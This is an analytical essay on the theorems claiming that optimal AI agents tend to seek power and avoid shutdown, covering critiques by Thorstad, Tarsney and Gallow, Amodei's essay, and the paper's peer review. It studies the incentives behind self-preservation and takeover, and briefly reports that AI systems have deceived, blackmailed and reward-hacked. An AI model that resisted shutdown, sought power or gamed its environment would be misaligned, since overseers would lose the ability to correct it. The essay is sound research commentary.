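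Three dream states are enough to copy everything the agent could do in either room. By the second option theorem, at least as many reassignments of the rewards then favour Dreamland as favour either room. With more states, the majority can become very large. Suppose a very patient agent could settle in any of ten places outside, and all the rewards are different. If the only other place is a single shutdown state, that state is the best place to settle in one of every 11 assignments of the rewards. If 90 dream states replace it, the best place is in Dreamland in 90 of every 100 assignments.

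Thorstad thinks this leaves the theorems' defenders with two bad answers. They can accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, but then designers could remove the threat by teaching agents about Dreamland. Or they can say that a sophisticated agent would notice that dreams are much alike and would treat Dreamland the same as being off. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for the second answer, but defenders who give it can no longer rely on the counting on which the shutdown result was based.

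Dreamland would probably fail as a safety measure. A company that builds an agent to run a factory wants it to have goals about the factory. Nothing in Dreamland advances those goals, so the agent would have the same reason to stay out of Dreamland as to stay switched on. The result that most reward functions favor Dreamland depends on counting those that distinguish between one dream and another, which few designers would have reason to write.

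The example works as an objection to counting. The log of actions in the 2021 forum debate posed the same problem, and Turner could give the same reply, that goals about the outside world don't depend on the extra states. If we consider only goals that give every dream state the same reward, Dreamland counts as one outcome again and is best in one of every 11 cases. But this reply assumes something about which goals agents are likely to have, and the orbit comparison was supposed to make such assumptions unnecessary.

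Tarsney can defend survival without counting the states in which an agent is off. Suppose an agent's goals concern the outside world, and that by staying on and doing nothing it could bring about exactly what would happen if it were destroyed. Survival then gives it every prospect that destruction does, and usually others, so an agent that maximises expected utility can't do worse by surviving and may do better. Adding dream states doesn't affect this argument, because they don't change what happens in the outside world.

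Tarsney admits that the argument is somewhat idealised. It fails if people would treat an idle machine differently from one that is off, as they might if they feared the idle machine. It also doesn't cover an agent that wants to be off as an end in itself.

### What an agent could easily have wanted

Thorstad's remaining objection would apply even if everyone agreed on how to count states. He imagines an agent on the original map that assigns 3 to shutdown, 2 to each of the two inner states of the left-hand room, 1 to each of the two in the right-hand room, and 0 to everything else. If this agent cares only about the long run, it shuts down. There are 1,680 ways to assign its eight values to the eight states, and shutdown is strictly best in only 321 of them, or about 19%. But the agent acts on the values it actually has, and Thorstad calls the rearranged ones "motivationally inert" because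 they play no part in its decisions.

The 19% might still matter if it measured how easily the agent could have turned out differently. On that interpretation, an agent that accepts shutdown does so by luck, because a slightly different design or training environment could have given it one of the other arrangements.

Thorstad tests this idea on himself. He is choosing between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. Swapping the two values produces a person who prefers robbery, but he doesn't think he came close to being that person. Adding the options of blackmailing or murdering her creates many more arrangements of values, most of which favour a crime, but it doesn't make him much more likely to have become a criminal.

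The example is persuasive partly because we know a good deal about how people acquire their values, whereas the theorems address a situation in which we know very little. Turner and colleagues offered only a default expectation. Anyone who has evidence about a particular training process should revise that expectation, as Krakovna and Kramar tried to do.

Thorstad believes we have enough evidence to revise the default substantially. Because designers choose the training data, he expects a superintelligent agent to learn enough about morality to conclude that switching itself off is better than disempowering humanity. He accepts that training will produce some unintended goals. By the usual definitions, even a system that valued green tea slightly too much would be misaligned. He argues that a system would cause a catastrophe only if it placed far too little weight on the harm of disempowering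 people, or valued something else so much that it outweighed that harm.

His evidence that this is unlikely includes a conversation with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that he describes as far from the best. He asked it to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would consider giving every living person tumours to speed up the research. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

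The answer shows that the model can recognise what is wrong with the plan. It is much weaker evidence of what a system would do if it could carry the plan out, since a system may describe good behaviour correctly and still behave badly. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which trains such systems, lists deception, blackmail and cheating by hacking software environments among the behaviours already seen in AI systems. None of these comes close to disempowering humanity, but they show that a system's moral knowledge is not a reliable guide to how it will behave.

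The objection about rearranged values is a new heading in Thorstad's 2026 version. It includes much of two challenges from the 2024 working paper, which were that the theorems assume almost nothing about the people who design AI systems and that they describe agents with little moral understanding or motivation. Two more of that paper's five challenges, premise shifting and threat durability (the point that Dreamland illustrates), remain under the same names. The 2026 version also adds a discussion of informal arguments from misaligned goals and omits a critique of Benson-Tilsen and Soares, which Thorstad keeps in a longer version.

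Thorstad's fifth challenge, the "wise fool" problem, no longer has its own heading. He had complained that the theorems treat agents as wise enough to defeat humanity, yet foolish enough for simple models of reinforcement learning to describe them. His case is stronger without this complaint, because the theorems assume nothing about how an agent thinks.

### What follows from ignorance about goals

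In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow asks whether instrumental convergence holds in a more general setting than Turner's. He imagines an agent called Sia with randomly selected desires. We can't infer how well one possible world satisfies them from how well another does. Gallow finds that a rational agent of this kind is still biased towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve its present desires, and give it more choices later. He finds no bias towards the other means on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources, and concludes that his results at best weakly support Bostrom's view that catastrophe is the default outcome.

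A small example shows how a bias against chance can arise. Suppose an agent can choose outcome A, outcome B, or a fair coin toss between C and D. Each outcome's value is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The toss is worth the average of two values, and an average is less likely than a single value to be very high. The toss is therefore the best option 7/24 of the time, or about 29%, rather than one-third.

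Two opposing biases affect plans for gaining power. If an early move opens up more choices later, more plans begin with that move, so the best plan is more likely to be among them. But such plans also tend to leave more to chance, which biases the choice against them. When a reader asked about a particular decision, Gallow replied that he had no idea which bias would be stronger.

His finding about desires is also disputed. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. If that is right, even less of Bostrom's list is supported.

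A commenter on *Instrumental Convergence?*, an earlier draft that Gallow posted, objected that real agents should value similar worlds similarly, which independent desires rule out. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini make a related criticism in *Artificial Intelligence*, their survey of arguments for catastrophic risk. They point out that safety depends on the goals future systems will have, and that Gallow's negative results also assume random desires. Thorstad relies on Gallow in his critique, but his own objection about the old lady applies here as well. If that objection is right, facts about random goals can't show whether an actual agent will seek power. Gallow's results therefore remove some support for the claim that AI is dangerous, but they aren't evidence that it is safe.

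Tarsney also begins from ignorance about an agent's goals, but he finds more support for the claim that agents would seek power. His agents move through a decision tree, making choices and meeting chance events until they reach a final outcome. Each strategy gives a lottery, which assigns a probability to every outcome, and an agent has more power when it can choose from a wider range of lotteries. Tarsney draws the agent's utility function from a distribution that favours no outcome over another and rules out no pattern of values. Unlike Gallow, he doesn't require the values of different outcomes to be independent.

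If one option offers every lottery that another does and more, such an agent is more likely to choose it. If the extra lotteries extend the range in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it. Having more money or computing power might have this effect by improving the agent's chances whatever it wants. That would be the kind of support for resource-gathering that the NeurIPS paper lacked. Tarsney calls the connection tenuous, because real resources don't help with every goal. Real choices also tend to close off some possibilities while opening others, so one option rarely offers everything that another does.

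He therefore tries, like Turner, to compare sets of lotteries after swapping the names of outcomes. This covers more cases but gives a weaker result. In one of his examples, going up leads to a single lottery that gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Going down leads to a choice between two lotteries, with probabilities 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 or 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. After outcomes 1 and 2 swap names, going down offers the lottery that going up originally did, plus another. But outcome 3 has the same probability in every lottery, so the agent goes up whenever it prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2. It is equally likely to have the opposite preference, so the additional lottery doesn't make it any more likely to go down.

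Many pairs of options can't be ranked without further information. Suppose there are four outcomes. With one kind of power, the agent can eliminate an outcome of its choice, leaving the other three equally likely. With another, it can raise the probability of one outcome to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. The table shows the most that two agents can expect from each kind of power.

| Agent | Eliminate one outcome | Raise one outcome to 1/2 |
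|---|---|---|
| Easy to please (three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0) | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Hard to please (one outcome worth 1, three worth 0) | 0.33 | 0.50 |

An agent that is easy to please wants to avoid a single bad outcome, while one that is hard to please wants a single good outcome. Tarsney proves that, because either kind of goal might be more common, no complete ranking of options by power can predict which option an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose.

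### How much would an agent risk?

The problem of ranking does not arise for absolute power. An agent that can bring about any outcome with certainty can get the one it most prefers, so no option is better than absolute power, whatever the agent's preferences. By continuity, near-absolute power is almost as attractive.

That doesn't mean every agent would try to get it. Say that absolute power is worth 1 to an agent and a failed attempt is worth 0. Let $v$ be the value of what it expects if it makes no attempt, and $p$ the chance that an attempt fails. An agent that maximises expected utility makes the attempt if

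$$1-p>v.$$

If the agent expects 0.9 without seeking power, it needs more than a 90% chance of success to make seeking power worthwhile, but if it expects 0.2, just over 20% is enough. People could therefore make seeking power less attractive by reducing its chance of success, or by giving the agent good prospects without it.

Tarsney therefore thinks we may learn little from instrumental convergence about AI systems in a world like the present one, with many powerful rivals, where nobody can expect to control everything and trying has serious drawbacks. A good chance of near-absolute power is a clearer condition for Catastrophic Goal Pursuit than any in the theorems. But this condition concerns capabilities and circumstances, and the rest of the argument still depends on agents having goals that people don't share.

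The two philosophers also apply different standards of proof. Thorstad says that Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is a strong claim that needs a correspondingly strong argument. Tarsney remarks that a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent seeks power would be more than enough to worry about. Bales and colleagues advise readers to treat such arguments as attempts to establish plausibility rather than proof.

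The lower standard is more appropriate for deciding whether to take precautions, since people insure against fires they don't expect. But even it requires some estimate of how likely the danger is, and counting reassigned rewards doesn't provide one.

### Does the argument still describe very capable agents?

In January 2026, Amodei's essay brought a similar dispute to a much wider audience. He rejects both the view that AI systems trained to follow instructions could never become dangerous and the view that powerful systems will inevitably seek power.

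As Amodei describes the usual argument that AI systems will inevitably seek power, companies train a system on many tasks, such as writing an app, proving a theorem or designing a drug. Gaining power would help with all of them, so the system learns a general tendency to seek power and then acts on it in the real world, at people's expense. He thinks people who make this argument mistake "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" for "definitive proof". He adds that people who don't build AI systems every day badly underestimate how often neat stories about AI turn out to be wrong.

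The theorems use exact terms, but they can't make the argument about training more precise, because they concern which behaviour is optimal, not what a system learns from its tasks.

Amodei's more specific complaint is that the argument assumes a system with one narrow, coherent goal, which it pursues by working out the most effective means. He says Anthropic's researchers have found models to be much more complicated, with a wide range of humanlike motivations, or personas, picked up from the text they learn to predict. He says later training is believed to select among these personas more than it gives the model a new goal, and that it can also teach the model how to go about its work. Part of this complaint applies to Turner's mathematical model, because an optimal policy always chooses the most effective means. But the goal in Turner's model needn't be narrow, since a reward function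 can represent many concerns at once.

Amodei still thinks the risk is real, but his argument doesn't require most goals to favour power. He says models develop strange behaviours for many reasons, and some could be persistent and destructive. A model might imitate the rebellious machines in science fiction, or decide that people deserve extermination for how they treat animals. It might also have a power-hungry personality, much as some people enjoy the idea of being an evil mastermind.

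One critic replied online that instrumental convergence is a fact about the world, useful for understanding markets, biology and computer security. If it doesn't predict how current AI systems behave, the critic argued, that is because they aren't very powerful yet. The critic added that a system without instrumentally convergent tendencies would be too weak for what people want from it, and that if someone did build a powerful system without them, someone else could easily build a stronger one that had them.

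Another commenter defended Amodei with the example of a programming agent. The agent might understand that taking over the world would slightly improve its chances of finishing a piece of software. It would still just write the code, because training had shaped it to write code and not to maximise the probability that the software exists. The commenter admitted that people show both patterns, since experts often act well from trained habit but reaching the Moon requires working backwards from the goal.

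The critic's claim about powerful systems is hard to test if a system counts as powerful only when it seeks power. Amodei's essay avoids this problem by calling an AI system powerful if, among other things, it is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can work on its own for hours, days or weeks. If engineers built such a system and it did not seek more power than its task required, the critic would be wrong about what capability requires. The warning about rivals might still be right, but it is a prediction about what people will choose to build.

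Amodei concedes that AI systems become coherent over longer periods as they grow more capable, because longer tasks require it. That coherence might come from trained habits that hold up for longer, or from choosing actions for their consequences. Only in the second case would the systems resemble the agents in the theorems.

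## What did peer review catch, and what did it miss?

The power-seeking theorems influenced reinforcement learning researchers partly because they appeared at NeurIPS, so it matters what peer review improved and which problems remained.

### The submission and the decision

NeurIPS accepted the paper as a spotlight, a distinction it gives to a small share of accepted papers. Turner and colleagues list it as 12 pages, or 44 with appendices. The proofs of the main results are in an appendix, which NeurIPS referees don't have to read, so acceptance doesn't mean that a referee checked every proof.

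The drafts and public comments used here show what changed while the paper was under review, but not who asked for each change. Only the referees' reports and the authors' replies could show that, and NeurIPS collected those on OpenReview, a website for running peer review. If a problem remains in the published text, review didn't remove it, but a referee may still have noticed it.

Others besides the referees were criticizing the paper at the time. Turner posted version 7, the one he had submitted to NeurIPS, on arXiv on 1 June 2021, and the forum reader Ofer responded with a long list of objections. Versions 8 and 9 followed in October and December. In the revised text, Turner and colleagues thank "our anonymous reviewers" and 29 people by name, including Adam Shimi, who had gone through the theorems in May, and Vanessa Kosoy, who had helped find the mistake in the 2019 post. Any of these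 people could have prompted a given revision, and the authors may also have found problems themselves.

### What a reader should expect

In the June abstract, Turner and his co-authors wrote that for most prior beliefs about the agent's reward function, "one should expect" optimal policies to seek power in environments with the right symmetries. In the revised abstract, they wrote that most reward functions make it optimal to seek power in those environments.

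The June wording is easy to misread because "most prior beliefs" refers to an orbit, which here means all the ways of reassigning one person's probabilities among the states. Suppose an agent can end up in one of three states, including shutdown, and its reward function gives 1 to one state and 0 to the other two. An engineer who designed the agent to switch itself off is 90% sure that shutdown gets the 1, and gives each of the other two states a 5% chance.

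Reassigning these probabilities produces two more sets of beliefs, each with 90% on a state other than shutdown. Under either set, avoiding shutdown has a 95% chance of being optimal. So avoiding shutdown is more likely than shutting down to be optimal under two of the three sets in the orbit, as the theorem requires. But the engineer holds the first set and should still expect the agent to shut down.

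The revised abstract avoids this problem because it is about what is optimal, not what anyone should believe. Turner and colleagues are less careful in the body of the paper, where they still write that their results don't depend on uncertainty about the reward function, because they also apply when we know which one the agent will optimise. But if we know the reward function, we can work out what is optimal without the theorem.

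### Patient agents and infinitely patient agents

Another revision changed the main theorem so that it covers only agents that maximise average reward. In June, Turner and colleagues had stated it for Blackwell optimal policies, which normally means policies that remain optimal at every discount rate close enough to 1. They had also claimed that optimality probability changes continuously as the discount rate reaches 1.

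A small environment shows why this was necessary. An agent at *start* can switch off permanently, or go through *hall* and then *stairs* to either *office* or *lab*, where it stays forever. Four of the six states, counting *off*, are worth 1 and the other two are worth 0. An agent might have a goal like this if it finds most situations acceptable and has no preference among them. There are 15 ways to choose which two states are worth 0.

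| How the agent counts future reward | Staying on is better | Switching off is better | Equally good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any discount rate strictly between 0 and 1 | 5 | 8 | 2 |
| Long-run average reward | 5 | 1 | 9 |

In five of the 15 cases, *off* is worth 0, and staying on is better because the agent can collect some reward elsewhere. In the other ten, *off* is worth 1, so an agent that switches off immediately collects 1 at every later step, and no plan can earn more. Staying on is equally good only in the two cases where *hall*, *stairs* and at least one of the two rooms are all worth 1. Switching off is strictly better in the remaining eight.

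What an agent passes through on the way makes no difference to it if it maximises average reward. Seven of those eight cases therefore become ties, and switching off wins only when both rooms are worth 0.

So at a discount rate of 0.999999, more of these assignments favour switching off than staying on. But this environment meets the theorem's conditions, because *off* is one final state and staying on leads to two others. Under the usual definition of Blackwell optimality, the June version of the theorem is false here unless it excludes reward functions like this one.

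The counterexample depends on equal rewards. If all six rewards are different, a patient enough agent goes to the best of the three final states, so staying on is optimal in two-thirds of the assignments. But rewards could easily be equal in practice, for example if a cleaning robot valued every state with a clean floor equally.

This is the clearest mathematical problem that Turner and colleagues fixed between submission and publication. A referee may have found it, but the drafts alone can't confirm that. They missed a sentence in the conclusion, where they still write, without mentioning average reward, that optimal policies tend to seek power when the agent can be shut down or destroyed. The environment above is a counterexample for agents that discount the future.

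### The known problems

The table sorts the main problems by kind. An error makes a claimed result false. A scope problem leaves the theorem true but misleads readers about where it applies. An application problem concerns the step from the mathematics to real AI systems.

| Problem | Kind | Who raised it in public | What the text of late 2021 does about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim that the move to more POWER is more likely to be optimal | Error | Kosoy and Shah, before the submission | Gives a counterexample in an appendix |
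| Claim about Blackwell optimal policies | Error | Not known | Restricts the theorem to average reward |
| Futures that overlap, as on the one-way street | Scope | Ofer, by June 2021 | Requires separate sets of futures |
| Breaking the vase now or later | Scope | Ofer, June 2021 | Adds the word "immediately" |
| Pac-Man ghosts that move at random | Scope | Ofer, June 2021 | Gives a general caution about chance, but keeps the example |
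| No simple description of the environments | Scope | Ofer, June 2021, and an earlier commenter | Offers examples and advice, but no simple test |
| Results that depend on how a modeller divides the world into states | Application | Ofer, May 2021 | Offers no general answer |
| No proof that agents gather resources at others' expense | Application | Turner and colleagues, by December 2020 | Labels the claim a conjecture |
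| Trained agents that fall short of the optimum | Application | Turner and colleagues, in the drafts | Gives an explicit caution |
| Trained agents that don't pursue their reward | Application | Ngo, 2021 | Gives no caution |

The table leaves out a column for the referees, because it would be blank. They may have raised several of these points independently.

The reviewers never saw the first error because Turner had withdrawn the claim before the submission. In the revised paper, Turner and colleagues warn directly against the claim, writing that it is wrong to think optimal policies seek POWER by definition. They explain that POWER depends on a mean, while optimality probability behaves more like a median, so the two can disagree.

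Ofer raised most of the scope problems, after probably more than 40 hours of reading. Few referees can give that much time to one submission, since a conference usually assigns each of them several. Ofer could also argue with Turner in public over many exchanges, and Turner narrowed his claim about the vase only after more than one. A referee who gets a single written reply might have let the matter drop.

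But the forum wasn't perfect either. Ofer's objection about the ghosts was correct, but it didn't change the Pac-Man example. No forum comment described in the earlier sections identified the problem with equal rewards, even though Ofer, Shimi and Turner had discussed the long-run theorem at length.

Some claims in the published text also go beyond the theorems, and a referee could have noticed this in less than 40 hours. In their conclusion, Turner and colleagues write that many real-world environments have symmetries that produce incentives to seek power, but they don't check whether any such environment has the exact symmetry that the theorems require.

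Their discussion of harm to people has a similar weakness. They cite experiments in which an agent told to minimise a human player's empowerment, an existing measure of control, behaved like an adversary, while one told to maximise it was helpful. These experiments suggest that taking control away from people is harmful, but not that an agent with some other goal would take it away. Turner and colleagues admit in the same paragraph that they don't yet understand when it would.

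### Was the problem of trained agents already disclosed?

The last two rows of the table are easy to confuse. Turner and colleagues caution that learned policies are rarely optimal and that their results don't prove that superintelligent agents will seek power. A defender of the review process could say that these caveats cover the difference between optimal and trained agents, so there was nothing left for a referee to catch.

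The caution covers only part of the difference between optimal and learned policies. A weak chess program plays suboptimally, but it can still reasonably be described as trying to win, and better training brings it closer to optimal play. Turner and colleagues had this kind of shortfall in mind when they expected their main conclusions to generalise to learned policies.

The robot that learned to take red objects has a different problem. It has learned something other than what the reward function describes, so more training in the same rooms doesn't fix it.

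Turner and colleagues assume that reward describes the agent's goal, and they introduce this assumption in a sentence that looks harmless. They write that we may be unsure which reward function an agent will optimise. One of their examples is that designers may not yet have chosen the extra rewards they will use to guide learning, which is uncertainty about the training signal. They then treat it as uncertainty about what the agent will pursue, without arguing that the two are the same.

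The referees have a reasonable excuse. In reinforcement learning theory, the reward function defines the task, and "optimal" means optimal for that task. A referee who accepts this convention can check the theorems without considering what goals a trained network has. The paper's title also refers only to optimal policies.

The excuse is weaker for the introduction. There, Turner and colleagues say they are grounding the claim that highly intelligent agents will tend to seek power, and they call optimal policies a reasonable way to formalise such agents. That is a claim about what intelligent agents are like, and a referee could fairly have asked for evidence. The objection was also available at the time, in both *Risks from Learned Optimization* and Ngo's comments to Turner on the forum.

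The published paper therefore states that trained agents may perform worse than optimal ones, but not that they may be pursuing a different goal. If a referee raised the second possibility, it had no visible effect on the text.

The paper's statement about its possible effects on society has a similar gap. Turner and colleagues consider whether their theory could somehow help people build agents that seek power and disempower humans, and judge that the benefit of understanding is greater. They don't consider whether the theory could mislead the people trying to prevent this, which is the harm Turner later warned about in a note he added to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* in May 2023.

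### The correction of January 2023

Turner and his co-authors added the missing caution in version 10, posted on arXiv in January 2023. In a footnote to the introduction's sentence about optimal policies and highly intelligent agents, they state that the paper assumes that "reward functions reasonably describe a trained agent's goals". They add that this is sometimes roughly true, as in chess with a reward only for winning, and sometimes not. They refer readers to Turner's 2022 essay on reward.

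The chess example is well chosen, as the dispute about AlphaZero showed. But "this paper assumes" is slightly misleading, because only someone who applies the theorems to a trained system has to make that assumption. The proofs don't involve a trained agent.

The footnote is also much milder than the warning on the forum post. The footnote, from January 2023, notes that an assumption sometimes fails. Four months later, the post's author added the warning, calling the post practically irrelevant to alignment. Just before the footnote, version 10 of the paper still has the sentence about grounding the claim that highly intelligent agents will tend to seek power.

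The first sentence of the abstract also changed. In late 2021, Turner and colleagues wrote of agents that seek power in pursuit of "their objectives". In version 10, this became "the objectives we specify for them", which makes it clearer that the objectives come from designers. The wording still relies on the assumption that the agents pursue those objectives, which Turner had come to doubt.

Whether readers see a correction depends on where they find the paper. In the comment on the arXiv listing, Turner and colleagues say they updated the paper after acceptance to point out that optimal policies can be "qualitatively divorced from real-world learned policies". "Qualitatively" goes further than the 2021 cautions, which described only a difference of degree. A Czech library catalogue has copied this comment along with the abstract, so its users see the warning before they open the paper.

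The NeurIPS proceedings page and the conference listing give the abstract without any such comment. Both abstracts have the newer phrase about the objectives we specify, so the authors may have revised the proceedings copy too, but the phrase doesn't establish that this copy contains the footnote. Someone who reads only the abstract on either page gets no warning about trained agents.

### How later work cites the paper

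Turner and Tadepalli left the symmetry condition out of the abstract of their 2022 follow-up, which NeurIPS also accepted. They write that in fully observable environments, most reward functions have an optimal policy that seeks power by keeping options open and staying alive. Without symmetries, this claim is false, as Ofer's one-way street shows. The abstract's next sentence, however, makes clear that trained agents need not be "even approximately reward-optimal".

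*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* cites the 2021 paper as a formal statement of the instrumental convergence thesis. This overstates what the paper formalizes. Turner and colleagues call the claim that power-seeking is convergently instrumental only "an instance" of that thesis, and their theorems don't cover the other aims on Bostrom's list, such as preserving one's goals. The citation is also surprising because Ngo, who co-wrote the citing paper, had objected to reasoning from optimal policies before the 2021 paper was published.

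More recent philosophical work is generally more careful. In a 2025 paper, Tarsney stays within what the theorems show when warning that results built on substantial assumptions give Bostrom's thesis only limited support. *The Veto Variable* (2026) also represents this work fairly, since it doesn't treat a theorem about optimal policies as evidence about a trained system.

Thorstad's critique of June 2026 is a stranger case, because he overstates one of the results he is criticising. He applies the second option theorem to shutdown at every discount rate, but the theorem's conditions fail there and its conclusion can be false. Suppose that six of the eight states in the two-room map are worth 1 and two are worth 0, which gives 28 possible assignments. For any discount rate strictly between 0 and 1, in seven of them shutting down is optimal and going right isn't. The reverse is true in only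 six, and the other 15 don't favour either action.

The error doesn't weaken Thorstad's argument much, because he credits his opponents with a stronger theorem than they have and still finds it insufficient. But it shows that a careful reader can think the paper's treatment of shutdown is more general than it is.

The Longterm Wiki, an online reference work that covers AI risk, describes the paper as showing that a tendency to seek power emerges from the structure of "many realistic environments", but the paper contains no theorem about how many realistic environments have the required structure. The summary correctly says that the theory concerns optimal policies. It doesn't mention that trained agents may pursue something else, although the copy of the paper stored on the same page includes the start of the 2023 footnote.

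Six other pages on the site cite the entry, including one on the case for existential risk from AI. The site also rates the paper's credibility based on where it appeared. It lists the venue as arXiv and rates the paper as good quality but less rigorous than work from peer-reviewed venues, even though NeurIPS had reviewed the paper and chosen it as a spotlight.
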